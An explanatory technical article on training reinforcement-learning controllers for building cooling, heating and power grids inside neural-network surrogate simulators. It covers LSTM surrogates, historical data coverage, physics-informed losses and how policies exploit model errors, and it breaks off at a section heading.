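# Reinforcement learning in learned energy simulators: how policies exploit model errors and how to limit it

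## Reinforcement learning with a learned energy simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that score well. Engineers use it to control heating and cooling in buildings, cooling in data centres, and boilers in power stations. *A Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Building Energy Management* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports that buildings accounted for 30% of the world's energy consumption in 2019, and dates the first use of reinforcement learning with deep neural networks in building energy management to 2017.

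Engineers seldom run the trial and error on the real equipment. They often fit a neural network to the equipment's operating records to predict energy use, and perhaps temperatures, and run the trial and error on that network. The real system, such as a building, cooling system or boiler, is the *plant*. The network that stands in for it is the *surrogate*; the literature also uses "world model", "digital twin" and "learned simulator" for much the same thing. The *policy* is the rule, usually a second neural network, that chooses an action from the current readings.

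### One step of a cooling controller

In this example with invented numbers, it is two o'clock on a summer afternoon, and the air on an office floor is at 25.3 °C. The air outside is at 31 °C, electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, and the upper limit of the occupants' comfort band is 25 °C. These values, the time of day and a weather forecast make up the *state*. The policy takes the state and returns an *action*, which here lowers the cooling setpoint by half a degree, raises it by half a degree, or leaves it unchanged. If the policy lowers the setpoint, the surrogate takes the state and that action and predicts that cooling will use 2.0 kWh over the next 15 minutes and leave the indoor air at 25.1 °C.

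A formula then turns the prediction into a *reward*, the negative sum of energy cost and discomfort. If each degree outside the band counts as €2, the reward is −(2.0 × 0.30) − (0.1 × 2) = −0.80. If the policy had left the setpoint unchanged, the surrogate might have predicted 1.5 kWh and 25.4 °C, for a reward of −0.45 − 0.80 = −1.25. The predicted 25.1 °C goes into the next state, the clock moves to 14:15, and the cycle repeats. The consumption and temperature used in the reward are both the surrogate's predictions, and nothing has happened in the office itself.

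After a batch of such steps, the training algorithm updates the policy by raising the probability of actions that led to a better total than usual for the state they were taken in, and lowering the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm, also limits how much one update can change those probabilities, because a single large update can ruin a working policy.

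Published controllers have the same basic structure but use more readings. In *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021), the action is likewise a cooling setpoint, and the 15-minute step is a compromise between capturing fast changes and keeping the data manageable. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts a heat pump every 15 minutes based on 27 numbers, including the margins to both comfort limits, the previous action and forecasts up to 12 hours ahead. Its reward is minus the energy use, minus a weight times the comfort violation. The paper cites a review of 79 building studies that found 68 different reward structures, with weights chosen by trial and error.

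### States, returns and horizons

The mathematical framework for reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′|s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

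Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Many algorithms also train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *advantage*, Â, is the return that followed an action minus the return expected from that state. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO move the policy's weights roughly along the average of ∇log π(a|s) · Â, which is the update described above, written in symbols.

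The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the policy's decisions take consequences into account. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), which serves as the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or 25 hours at 15 minutes a step, and a reward 25 hours away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.9 the horizon is only two and a half hours, so training gives little weight to the benefit of cooling a building at dawn to reduce electricity use in the afternoon, when it is expensive. However, a longer horizon requires the surrogate to stay accurate for longer.

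### Why train in a surrogate at all

The most obvious reason to train a policy in a simulator is that training on a real building would take too long. *Data-driven Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Building Energy Management* (Zhang, Seal and colleagues, 2021) mentions a controller that might need five million steps, or 47.5 simulated years, to match an ordinary feedback controller on a heating and cooling system. In *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020), each training run took a million half-hour steps, or about 57 years of operation. No building owner will wait that long, and few would accept the discomfort to occupants, wasted energy and strain on equipment caused by a policy that is still exploring.

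Physics simulators remove the danger and most of the waiting. EnergyPlus, the usual one for buildings, computes heat flows from a description of walls, windows and machinery. Someone has to write and calibrate that description for each building. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues argue in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) that this labour brings back the engineering bottleneck that reinforcement learning was supposed to remove. Detailed physics simulation can also be too slow. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), real-time optimisation in data centres became tractable once surrogate models replaced fluid-dynamics simulation in the control loop.

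A surrogate fitted to records takes comparatively little effort to build, since most large sites already log their sensors, and it runs fast. Policies trained this way have also been tested in real rooms. Mulayim and colleagues list a five-day trial from 2022 in a residential module in Dübendorf, Switzerland, where a policy trained in a recurrent-network simulator used 27% less energy than a measured baseline. The trial was short, but it shows that a policy trained in a surrogate can work in a real building.

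*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from stored records, without interacting with the plant. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as training on a fixed dataset that a *behaviour policy* collected once, with the new policy running on the real system only after training ends. In a building, the behaviour policy is whoever or whatever controlled the plant while the data were logged, often a *rule-based controller* with fixed setpoints and schedules. Some offline methods learn directly from the stored transitions, while others fit a surrogate to them and train the policy in it.

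*Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed scheme that repeats a cycle of controlling the building for a week, refitting the surrogate and training inside it. It needed five weeks of building data, whereas earlier surrogate-based work had needed six to twelve months. The building was itself a detailed simulation from BOPTEST, a public test suite for building controllers, and the forecasts were perfect, so five weeks is a best case.

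### Thermal inertia and memory

Buildings respond slowly. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the simplest useful description of a room:

C · dT/dt = (Tₒ − T)/R + Q

Here T is the room temperature, Tₒ is the outdoor temperature, C is the heat the room must absorb to warm by one degree, R is the resistance of the walls to heat flow, and Q is the heat from people, sun and equipment minus the heat removed by cooling. After a lasting change in Q, the temperature moves 63.2% of the way to its new level in a time RC, called the *time constant*. If the time constant is 20 hours, only about 1% of the eventual change happens in the first 15 minutes. The meter records the energy use immediately, but most of the effect on temperature comes in later steps.

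Real buildings also store heat where no sensor reaches. The planning model of Liebeskind and colleagues tracks five temperatures, including those of the walls, the floor and the building's internal mass, and has to estimate them from the measured room temperature and the heat pump's output. Two afternoons with identical readings can therefore develop differently if one followed a hot night and the walls are still warm. The measured readings alone don't satisfy the Markov property, so the process is called *partially observed*. The practical remedy is to use past readings as well as present ones.

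One way is to feed the network a fixed window of recent observations and actions, as Zhang and Kannan (2019) do in *Building HVAC Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning via Neural Network Based Model Approximation*. A *recurrent network* instead processes the readings one time step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarizes the earlier steps. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over long stretches because the training signal shrinks or grows exponentially as it passes back through many steps.

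The *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, eases this with a separate memory cell c and three gates, each a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the latest reading and its previous output:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate content g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes into the output h. Where f stays close to 1, a memory entry can persist almost unchanged over many steps. In a model of a building, such an entry could come to track something like the heat stored in the walls, although no sensor measured it.

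Memory can be built into the surrogate, the policy, or both. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts an LSTM in the policy because the controller has only limited measurements and must deal with delayed effects. An earlier experiment, *Direct Load Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads Based on Sparse Observations* (2017), withheld the building's air and wall temperatures and compared several networks. The LSTM's decisions were closer than an ordinary network's to those of a controller with full information. The ordinary network still reached a low cost, apparently by holding the air at the minimum temperature and ignoring the electricity price, so low cost alone was poor evidence that it had learned how the building behaves.

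### What the surrogate supplies

Learned energy simulators differ in how much of the simulated environment the network predicts. In some, the network supplies only the energy estimate used in the reward. The simulator that Naug and colleagues built for a campus building comes close to this. Every half hour, their policy changes the temperature of the air leaving the central ventilation unit by at most 2 °F. The simulator takes the next weather from historical records, and the supply-air temperature follows the chosen setpoint. LSTM models use the last three hours of readings to estimate heating and cooling energy, and another network predicts whether the heating valve is open. The reward uses these estimates to calculate savings relative to the old rule-based controller. The heating estimate is also listed as a state variable, so the networks' outputs are not confined to the reward. The comfort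 part of the reward measures how close the setpoint is to the occupants' preferred temperature. The training loop doesn't include room temperature, so a policy that left the rooms cold would not be penalized as long as its setpoints were close to that preferred temperature.

In the other arrangement, the surrogate supplies the next state as well as the reward. Zhang, Seal and colleagues describe an LSTM that takes the current state and action and returns both. Such a surrogate must generate at least every state variable that the policy takes as input, as Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) point out for a simulated call centre in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*. It need not predict all of them, however. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues use their network to predict only the change in room temperature, and replay weather, prices and time from the records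 because the heat pump does not affect them. They estimate the metered cost with a small fitted formula based on the heat pump's activity and the electricity price.

The effect of an error depends on what the network predicts. If it predicts only energy use, an error distorts the reward for that step but doesn't affect the simulated weather or setpoints. If it predicts the next state, an error in the predicted temperature becomes part of the input to the next prediction. A simulated sequence that feeds predictions back in this way is called a *rollout*, and errors can build up along it. Predicting the next state also lets the policy learn from delayed effects, such as a cool night reducing energy use the next afternoon, which an energy-only surrogate captures poorly or not at all.

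Either way, the policy's reward depends on what the network predicts, so training can produce *model exploitation*, in which a policy scores well in the surrogate because the surrogate is wrong, and does worse on the plant. Suppose the office's operators never let the setpoint rise above 25 °C in a heatwave. The surrogate then has to extrapolate for a setpoint of 27 °C, and if it happens to predict a comfortable room at almost no cost, the policy will learn to choose that setpoint and appear to save energy. The *exploitation gap* is the return that the surrogate predicts for a policy minus the return that the plant delivers. Such prediction errors can be large. When Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues tested their surrogate on action sequences that the building had not gone through, its temperature error over a one-day rollout was about ten times as large as on the sequences in its training data.

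### Planning at every step or training beforehand

A controller can also use a surrogate during operation. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller searches at each step for the sequence of actions that a model predicts will be best over the coming hours. It carries out only the first action, takes new measurements and searches again. Liebeskind and colleagues plan 24 hours ahead in 96 steps of 15 minutes and repeat the calculation at every step. Zhang and Kannan used MPC with a neural network fitted to data from a simulated two-room data centre. Their controller generates random action sequences, runs each through the network and keeps the best. It used 17.1 to 21.8% less energy than baseline controllers, but the search was too slow for real-time use, so they trained a second network to imitate its choices.

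A policy trained beforehand can choose an action in milliseconds because it needs only one pass through a network. Like MPC, it works from fresh measurements, but training has already fixed how it responds to them. With MPC, an engineer can correct the model or change the comfort band, and the next search will use the change. MPC is also vulnerable to the surrogate's errors, because a search through many action sequences tends to pick those whose cost the model underestimates.

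Performance comparisons have not settled the choice between MPC and reinforcement learning. Liebeskind and colleagues found that with a heavy weight on comfort, MPC and two reinforcement-learning algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use, while treating comfort as a hard limit rather than a weighted term in the objective changed energy use by 7 to 33%. But their policies trained in a near-exact copy of the test building, so they had hardly any model error to exploit. Mulayim and colleagues ran one controller of each kind for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy and reinforcement learning 20.9%, but the confidence intervals were so wide that the difference means little. They estimated that the control work for another house would take five days with MPC and two with reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement-learning controller also solved a planning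 problem every hour, using a thermal model that it kept adjusting, so the trial is weak evidence about policies trained wholly inside a surrogate.

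## Building the surrogate from historical records

A large building or power station logs hundreds of channels, including temperatures, valve positions, fan speeds and meter readings. Before fitting a surrogate to them, an engineer has to decide which quantities the simulation will replay from the records, which it will calculate, and which a neural network will predict.

### What the network has to predict

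The simulation can replay weather, prices and the calendar, and the policy supplies setpoints and fan speeds. Anything that responds to the policy's actions, such as room temperature, a chiller's heat load or the machines' power draw, has to be calculated by a formula or a neural network.

Once a rollout leaves the recorded history, no sensor supplies the surrogate's inputs, so the simulation has to generate them. In *MF^2*, Wang and Lin (2023) predicted the hourly consumption of a heat pump in a very well insulated home in Beijing. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. With the supply, exhaust and fresh-air temperatures among the inputs, the model reached an R² of 0.95. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.) But the simulation could not generate those three temperatures for the next hour. Without them, R² fell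 to 0.86, the typical error rose from 0.15 to 0.24 kWh, and the model no longer reliably predicted whether the heat pump was on. No policy trained in that version became usable. Wang and Lin got a working policy only after restricting the data to hours when the compressor ran, which raised R² to 0.92 but left a person to switch the system on and off. The relevant accuracy is therefore that of the model the policy trains in, which may be much lower than that of the best model the records allow.

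A policy may also neglect a quantity that its reward leaves out. In *From Data To Control*, de Wit, Schomaker and Broekhuizen (2022) built surrogates of four spaces in Dutch public buildings and trained a policy in each. In three of the spaces, the policy used 5 to 15% less simulated energy than the existing controller. In the fourth, a large entry hall, it used 47% less. They consider the 47% optimistic because the hall's existing controller regulated carbon dioxide as well as temperature, while the new policy's reward did not account for stale air.

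### Calculating the energy terms or learning them

Some energy terms need no network. For a fan pushing air through ducts of fixed resistance, power rises with the cube of speed:

P = Pᵣ · (n/nᵣ)³

Here n is the fan speed, and Pᵣ and nᵣ are the rated power and speed. At 80% speed the fan draws 51% of its rated power, and at half speed 12.5%. For a chiller, engineers often use a fitted polynomial:

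P = Pᵣ · (c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²) · g(T₁, T₂)

The variable x is the cooling load as a fraction of capacity, and g is another polynomial that corrects for the temperatures of the chilled water and the water or air that carries the heat away. The coefficients come from the manufacturer's data or the site's meter readings.

The alternative is a network that predicts consumption directly. Suppose a site's fans have always run at between 60 and 90% of full speed. A network fitted to those records has to extrapolate at 100%, and if it predicts too little power there, the policy can run the fans at full speed while the simulator counts almost no extra energy use. Under the cube law, predicted power always rises with speed, so the policy can't exploit full speed in this way.

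The formula has errors too. In many ventilation systems, dampers open and close while a controller holds the duct pressure steady, and power then falls more slowly than the cube of fan speed. If the true exponent at some site were 2, a fan at half speed would draw 25% of its rated power instead of 12.5%, and a policy trained with the cube law would slow the fans too much. The formula also omits motor losses at low speed and the effect of clogged filters. A policy can exploit a wrong formula just as it exploits a wrong network, but the formula's error is smooth, and an engineer can find it with a few meter readings at different speeds. Errors in the inputs also carry through the formula. Fan speed is exact because the policy sets it, but the chiller's load is usually a prediction.

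In *Data-driven district energy management with surrogate models and deep reinforcement learning*, Pinto, Deltetto and Capozzoli (2021) use LSTMs only to predict the indoor temperature of four simulated commercial buildings one hour ahead. The policy chooses how much cooling each heat pump delivers, and a model based on a European standard for part-load operation converts that into electricity use. An error in an LSTM therefore cannot make the electricity use look lower, but it can make too little cooling look comfortable, and the policy can exploit that. *Building HVAC Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning via Neural Network Based Model Approximation*, by Zhang, Kuppannagari and colleagues, instead uses one network to predict both the room temperatures in a simulated data centre and the power drawn by its servers and cooling equipment. The energy and temperature parts of the reward therefore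 both depend on the network's predictions.

For some plants, such as coal-fired boilers, no compact formula gives efficiency from the many valve and damper positions, so the simulator has to learn that relationship from historical records. Where a formula exists but is crude, an engineer can train a network to predict the difference between the formula's output and the metered value, and cap the size of that correction. The cap limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the network.

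### Training an LSTM step by step

Suppose the surrogate for an office has to predict two things over the next 15 minutes: the change in room temperature and the energy used for cooling. One training example consists of a *window* of recent records and the values that followed. The window here covers 12 rows, from 11:15 to 14:00 on a summer day, with invented numbers:

| Time | Room (°C) | Outdoors (°C) | Sun (W/m²) | Cooling, last 15 min (kWh) | Setpoint, next 15 min (°C) | Clock (sine, cosine) |
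|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:15 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 610 | 1.1 | 25.0 | 0.20, −0.98 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 13:45 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 700 | 1.5 | 25.0 | −0.44, −0.90 |
| 14:00 | 25.3 | 31.0 | 690 | 1.5 | 24.5 | −0.50, −0.87 |

The input is this array of 12 × 7 = 84 numbers. The sine and cosine place the time of day on a circle, so 23:45 and midnight are close together. The desired output is two numbers from the 14:15 record, the change in room temperature (−0.2 °C) and the energy used for cooling (2.0 kWh). The next example starts 15 minutes later, so a year of records yields about 35,000 examples.

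The setpoint column holds the actions. Its last entry, 24.5 °C, is the action whose effect the network must predict. During policy training, the policy fills in that cell. Each row must contain only what the controller could have known at that time, plus the action it then chose. If the 14:00 row includes the meter reading for 14:00 to 14:15, the network can copy the answer, and it will do very well on test data but fail in a rollout.

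The logged action should also be the command itself. Wang and Lin had no record of the temperature setpoint, so they used the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump instead. That temperature is partly a result of the heating, so a model fitted to it learns how measured temperatures and consumption vary together, which may differ from what happens when somebody changes the thermostat.

The right window length depends on how long past conditions keep affecting the plant. Zhang, Kuppannagari and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps of 15 minutes. They compared day-long rollouts with the behaviour of their simulated data centre under the same random actions, using weather from four American locations. With 20 steps, or five hours, the predictions were off by 14 to 19% on average. With 10 steps the deviation ranged from 19 to 108%, and one predicted temperature diverged with Chicago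 weather. But 5 steps did better than 10 in three of the four locations, so some of these differences probably come from chance in the training. Pinto and colleagues chose 12 hourly values. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) goes beyond the usual histories and recurrent networks by modelling the drift that stored heat will cause and giving that estimate to the policy.

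Before training, the engineer rescales every column, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a power reading in thousands of watts would outweigh a temperature that varies by two or three degrees.

Zhang, Kuppannagari and colleagues train on the change in each reading rather than its next value, because consecutive readings are so similar that a network can predict well while ignoring the action. For example, if room temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C over a season but typically moves by 0.15 °C in a quarter of an hour, a model that repeats the current temperature reaches an R² of 1 − (0.15/1.5)² = 0.99. Any surrogate should at least beat that model. Wang and Lin's models of bedroom temperature also had an R² of about 0.99, but in a home with 25 cm of wall insulation, where temperature changes slowly, that is weak evidence that the models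 had learned the effect of the heating.

The *loss* measures how far the outputs are from the record. With the change in temperature ΔT, the energy E, a hat for predictions, and standard deviations σ for scaling, the mean squared error over N examples is

L = (1/N) Σ ½ [ ((ΔT̂ − ΔT)/σ_T)² + ((Ê − E)/σ_E)² ]

Suppose the half-trained network predicts −0.1 °C and 1.8 kWh for the example above, and the standard deviations are 0.2 °C and 0.5 kWh. The two squared errors are 0.25 and 0.16, so this example contributes 0.205 to the average. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affected the loss, back through all 12 steps of the window, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It does this for one batch of perhaps a hundred examples at a time. One pass through all the data is an *epoch*.

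Training the network for more epochs can make control worse. Zhang, Kuppannagari and colleagues tried 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs and got the best control from 30. Longer training can fit the network so closely to its current data that it performs poorly when conditions change.

To notice this, the engineer needs data the network has not trained on, and has to split the records by time. Examples that start 15 minutes apart share 11 of their 12 rows, so a random split would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set. Engineers usually train on an early block of the records, use a later block to decide when to stop, and test on the last, leaving a gap of at least one window between blocks. They compute the scaling constants from the training block alone. The blocks should also span the seasons. For the version of their simulator that worked, Wang and Lin kept back 144 consecutive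 hours to test the policy, which cannot show how the policy behaves in other weather.

The choice of network seems to matter less than this preparation, though the evidence is limited. None of Wang and Lin's LSTMs converged, and their R² was slightly below zero, as it would be for a model that always predicts roughly the average. XGBoost did well on the same records, so the training set-up is a more likely cause than the LSTM architecture itself. *Data driven predictive control for smart HVAC system in IoT integrated buildings* compares 16 LSTM variants before combining the best with a reinforcement-learning agent, and reports a 17.4% gain in energy efficiency.

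### Training on the network's own predictions

The procedure so far is *one-step training*, in which every input comes from the records. Errors build up during a rollout, so after a few hours the window may hold a combination of values that never occurred in the building, and one-step training does not prepare the network for such inputs.

An obvious remedy is to train on rollouts. The network predicts K steps in a row, each time taking its previous prediction as input, and the loss averages the errors over all K steps. At the start of training this works badly, because the first predictions are so poor that the later ones have nothing sensible to build on. *Scheduled sampling* makes the change gradually. At every step of the training rollout the next input is

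- the recorded value, with probability ε
- the network's own prediction, with probability 1 − ε

and ε falls from 1 to 0 as training proceeds. Feeding in the recorded value is also known as *teacher forcing*. Weather and actions still come from the records throughout.

de Wit and colleagues trained their surrogates in this way on readings from real buildings. They used gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM without the separate memory cell. One such network, the encoder, reads several hours of past observations and condenses them into a list of numbers. A second, the decoder, starts from that list and predicts forwards one step at a time. The chance of teacher forcing fell to zero over the first 10 epochs, and the error settled after about 25. On test data the average temperature error was between 0.16 and 0.24 °C for predictions several hours ahead. A policy trained in one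 of these surrogates then heated an actual sports hall and brought it to the setpoint, although the trial was too short to measure savings. They did not train a one-step version for comparison, so the study cannot show how much scheduled sampling contributed.

Training the network on rollouts of its own predictions can teach it false dynamics. Suppose the recorded room temperature was 25.1 °C at one step and 25.2 °C at the next, but the network has drifted and predicted 25.6 °C for the first step. A real room at 25.6 °C would stay at about that temperature for the next 15 minutes. But the training target is the recorded 25.2 °C, so the network learns that a room half a degree too warm cools by 0.4 °C on its own. A policy could exploit this by letting the room overheat and waiting for it to cool without using energy. Short training rollouts reduce the problem because the drift stays small.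 The problem can remain even if rollout error on recorded data falls, so the surrogate's response to changed actions needs separate checks.

### Zou, Yu and Ergan's air handling units

Zou, Yu and Ergan (2020) published an early and much-cited example of the whole procedure, *Towards Optimal Control of Air Handling Units Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Network*. They trained LSTMs on two years of records from each of three air handling units, the cabinets of fans, filters and coils that condition the air for part of a building. The LSTMs predicted the next state from the current state and action. In 2022, de Wit and colleagues knew of no other study that had trained a building policy in a model learned from the building's own data.

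Each unit has its own policy, which chooses the unit's setpoints. Zou, Yu and Ergan trained the policies with *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), which uses two networks. One estimates the expected return Q(s, a). The other outputs an action as a continuous number, and training moves that number towards the value with the highest estimated return. DDPG is well suited to setpoints because its actions are continuous. However, training also pushes the policy strongly towards actions with a high predicted return, including those whose return the surrogate overestimates.

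Zou, Yu and Ergan reported savings of 27 to 30% with comfort maintained, but they both trained and tested the policies on LSTMs, not on the actual units. They built the training simulators from the first year's records and the test simulators from the second year's. The savings are thus the difference between the consumption an LSTM predicted for the new policy and the units' actual consumption.

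A test simulator trained on another year's data can expose errors peculiar to the first network, such as a bad extrapolation that arose by chance. It is much less likely to expose errors that both networks share, because their data came from the same sensors and probably reflect much the same operating habits. If the old controller never used a certain combination of setpoints in either year, both LSTMs have to extrapolate its consumption. The 27 to 30% saving is evidence that the policies do well in two models of the same equipment, but the metered saving could have been anywhere from most of that to none.

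Later work has often improved the predictor but kept this kind of evaluation. Li and Zou (2025), in *How far back shall we peer?*, replaced the LSTM with a transformer, which can draw directly on any part of a long history. In tests on recorded data, they report predictions 30.5% more accurate than a bidirectional LSTM's and electricity use 35.3% lower than under rule-based control. Accuracy on records made by the old controller is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual actions that a new policy may prefer.

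Over the 144 test hours, Wang and Lin's surrogate predicted 132 kWh for the policy and 147 kWh for a constant setpoint of 26.2 °C, a saving of 10.06%. In the same simulation, one bedroom stayed at 16.5 to 17.5 °C, below the 18 °C lower limit for which the home was designed. Part of the saving may therefore have come from colder rooms, even if every prediction was right.

### What the records cover

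A surrogate can learn the effect of an action only if the records contain that action in varied circumstances, and conventional controllers vary their actions very little. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical rule for holding a building at 22 °C. The controller raises the setpoint by half a degree if the measured temperature is 21.2 °C or lower, lowers it by half a degree at 22.8 °C or higher, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its records therefore contain no examples of a setpoint being lowered in a cold room or raised in a hot one, and more years of data from the same controller would not add any.

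The gap can reverse the apparent effect of an action. A controller cools hardest on hot afternoons, so the records pair strong cooling with warm rooms. If the inputs leave out the sunshine or the number of people that made the rooms warm, a network may predict that cooling heats them. Its predictions will still be good under the old controller, because strong cooling and warm rooms still occur together. A policy trained in such a surrogate would learn to switch the cooling off.

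*Planned excitation* breaks the link between circumstances and actions by varying the actions deliberately for a time. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* sets out a method that Lazic and colleagues (2018) used in data-centre cooling. Each control variable follows a random walk within safe limits:

aₜ₊₁ = clip(aₜ + u, a_min, a_max), with u drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ

The clip function keeps the value between the limits, and Δ bounds each change so that sudden swings do not damage the equipment. With limits of 23 and 26 °C and a Δ of 0.5 °C, an office's setpoint would wander through the whole range over several hours. Past records can help set the limits. If there are none, the operator starts with narrow limits and widens them.

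*BuilDyn* (2026), a software package for generating building data, compares data from three excitation strategies with data from two standard controllers in a simulated heated building. One is a proportional-integral controller, which reacts to the present temperature error and its accumulated sum. The other switches the heating on below one threshold and off above another. A reinforcement-learning agent in training visited many states that the standard controllers never reached, and the excitation data overlapped with the agent's states far more than the controller data did. The three strategies covered different parts of the agent's range, which is a reason to combine them.

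Excitation is easy in a simulator, where Pinto and colleagues produced their training data by randomly varying the share of the ideal cooling load that each building received. In an occupied building, excitation makes people less comfortable and uses extra energy. Limiting it to nights and weekends avoids disturbing the occupants, but then the records contain no excitation with people, computers and midday sun in the rooms.

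Operators can restrict the policy to actions that the records contain. Wang and Lin did so by allowing only setpoints between 18 and 28 °C. But a range for a single variable is a loose restriction because it ignores the conditions in which each value was recorded. A setpoint of 20 °C may be common in the records for mild days and absent from those for cold spells, yet the range allows it in both.

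#### Surrogates trained on other policies' trajectories

If excitation is possible, the next choice is what kind of behaviour to record. Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2024), in *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They collected datasets of 100,000 transitions from several sources:

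- a random policy
- an expert policy trained to do the task well
- an exploring policy trained to visit as wide a variety of states as possible
- mixtures of these
- states picked evenly from the whole state space, without any policy

They fitted surrogates to each dataset and tested them on all the others. For Ant, the mixture of data from random, expert and exploring policies gave the best average R², 0.57. Data from the exploring policy alone gave 0.52, from the random policy 0.45 and from the expert 0.43. Adding only random data to the expert data barely improved the score. Sampling states evenly gave an R² below −1, apparently because most of those states never occur in practice.

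In the pole-balancing task, which has only four state variables, evenly sampled data gave the best result, up to 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the full mixture and only 0.40 for the expert's data. A good balancer hardly moves the pole, so its records contain little about what happens when the pole tips. A well-tuned building controller presents the same difficulty because it keeps the temperature near the setpoint, and its records rarely show how the building behaves further away.

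These were deterministic benchmark tasks, and the exact figures will not carry over to buildings. Engineers also cannot sample a building's states evenly, because they cannot set the temperature inside the walls at will. Even the best average for Ant was poor. Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli warn that errors may compound until a rollout is pure noise after a few steps.

### Adding physical equations

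Known physics can fill some of the gaps that records leave. A *physics-informed neural network* has an extra term in its loss that grows when its outputs violate an equation. With the earlier equation for a room's heat balance, the loss might be

L = L_data + λ · mean[ (C · dT/dt − (Tₒ − T)/R − Q)² ]

L_data is the usual prediction error, and the bracket is the imbalance between heat stored and heat gained. The weight λ sets how much the equation counts in training. The second term needs no measured outcome, so training can also apply it to temperatures and cooling rates that never occurred. This term cannot correct a wrong or incomplete equation. The room's heat capacity C and the walls' resistance R also usually have to be estimated from the same limited records.

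In *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025) study such networks using a simulated electricity grid with six nodes, including a wind farm, solar panels, a battery and a charging station for electric cars. Every 15 minutes the policy decides how much renewable power to accept and how to use the battery. The simulator is slow because it has to solve the grid's power-flow equations by repeated approximation at each step.

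The surrogate consists of three networks. Two predict what the generators and the battery will do when the policy asks for more than their limits allow. The last predicts the voltages V at the nodes, and its loss is the average squared imbalance in the power-flow equations. For active power, the imbalance at node i is

Pᵢ − Σₖ |Vᵢ||Vₖ|(Gᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ)

P is the power fed into the node, θ is the phase difference between two nodes, and G and B are known properties of the lines. Training draws inputs from across their permitted ranges and needs no examples from the simulator. A formula then computes the reward from the predicted powers and voltages. Only one auxiliary model, which detects grid collapse, was trained on simulator data.

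The purely data-driven alternatives were XGBoost, decision trees, random forests, linear regression and an ordinary deep network, each trained on 100,000 simulator transitions. XGBoost had the best R² on test data, with the physics-informed surrogate close behind. But when an expert or a random policy ran through whole episodes, XGBoost's small errors accumulated, and the physics-informed surrogate had the smallest error. The physics-informed surrogate was also the only one in which PPO learned a working policy, as judged on the original simulator after every update. A step in it took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 19 in the simulator, and policy training took half as long.

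The experiment shows clearly that a high single-step R² does not make a surrogate suitable for policy training. It is weaker evidence that physics-informed networks beat data-driven ones on real plants, because the physics-informed networks were given the simulator's own equations, with every coefficient correct, and demand repeated exactly each day. In effect, they learned to solve known equations quickly, while the data-driven networks had to infer the grid's behaviour from examples.

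Those examples also came from either even sampling or a random policy. Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli had already found that a mixture including expert and exploring policies worked better on complex tasks, but this comparison did not use one. Each training episode started from a random state in the whole state space, so the policy may have started in regions that the random policy's records did not cover. Poor coverage may therefore explain some of the competitors' failure.

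Alsheikhi, Farhadi and Zamanifar (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems*, report the same 50% cut in training time and nearly tenfold faster steps as the 2025 study. Their test grid, networks and training settings also match that study's, and much of the text parallels it, so the paper is not independent confirmation. They also cite a heating controller whose surrogate combined the ordinary prediction error with a penalty from a resistance-and-capacity model of the room. That surrogate is a better guide for a project that starts from historical records, because it needs only a rough equation, which the data can correct.

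## How a policy exploits the surrogate's errors

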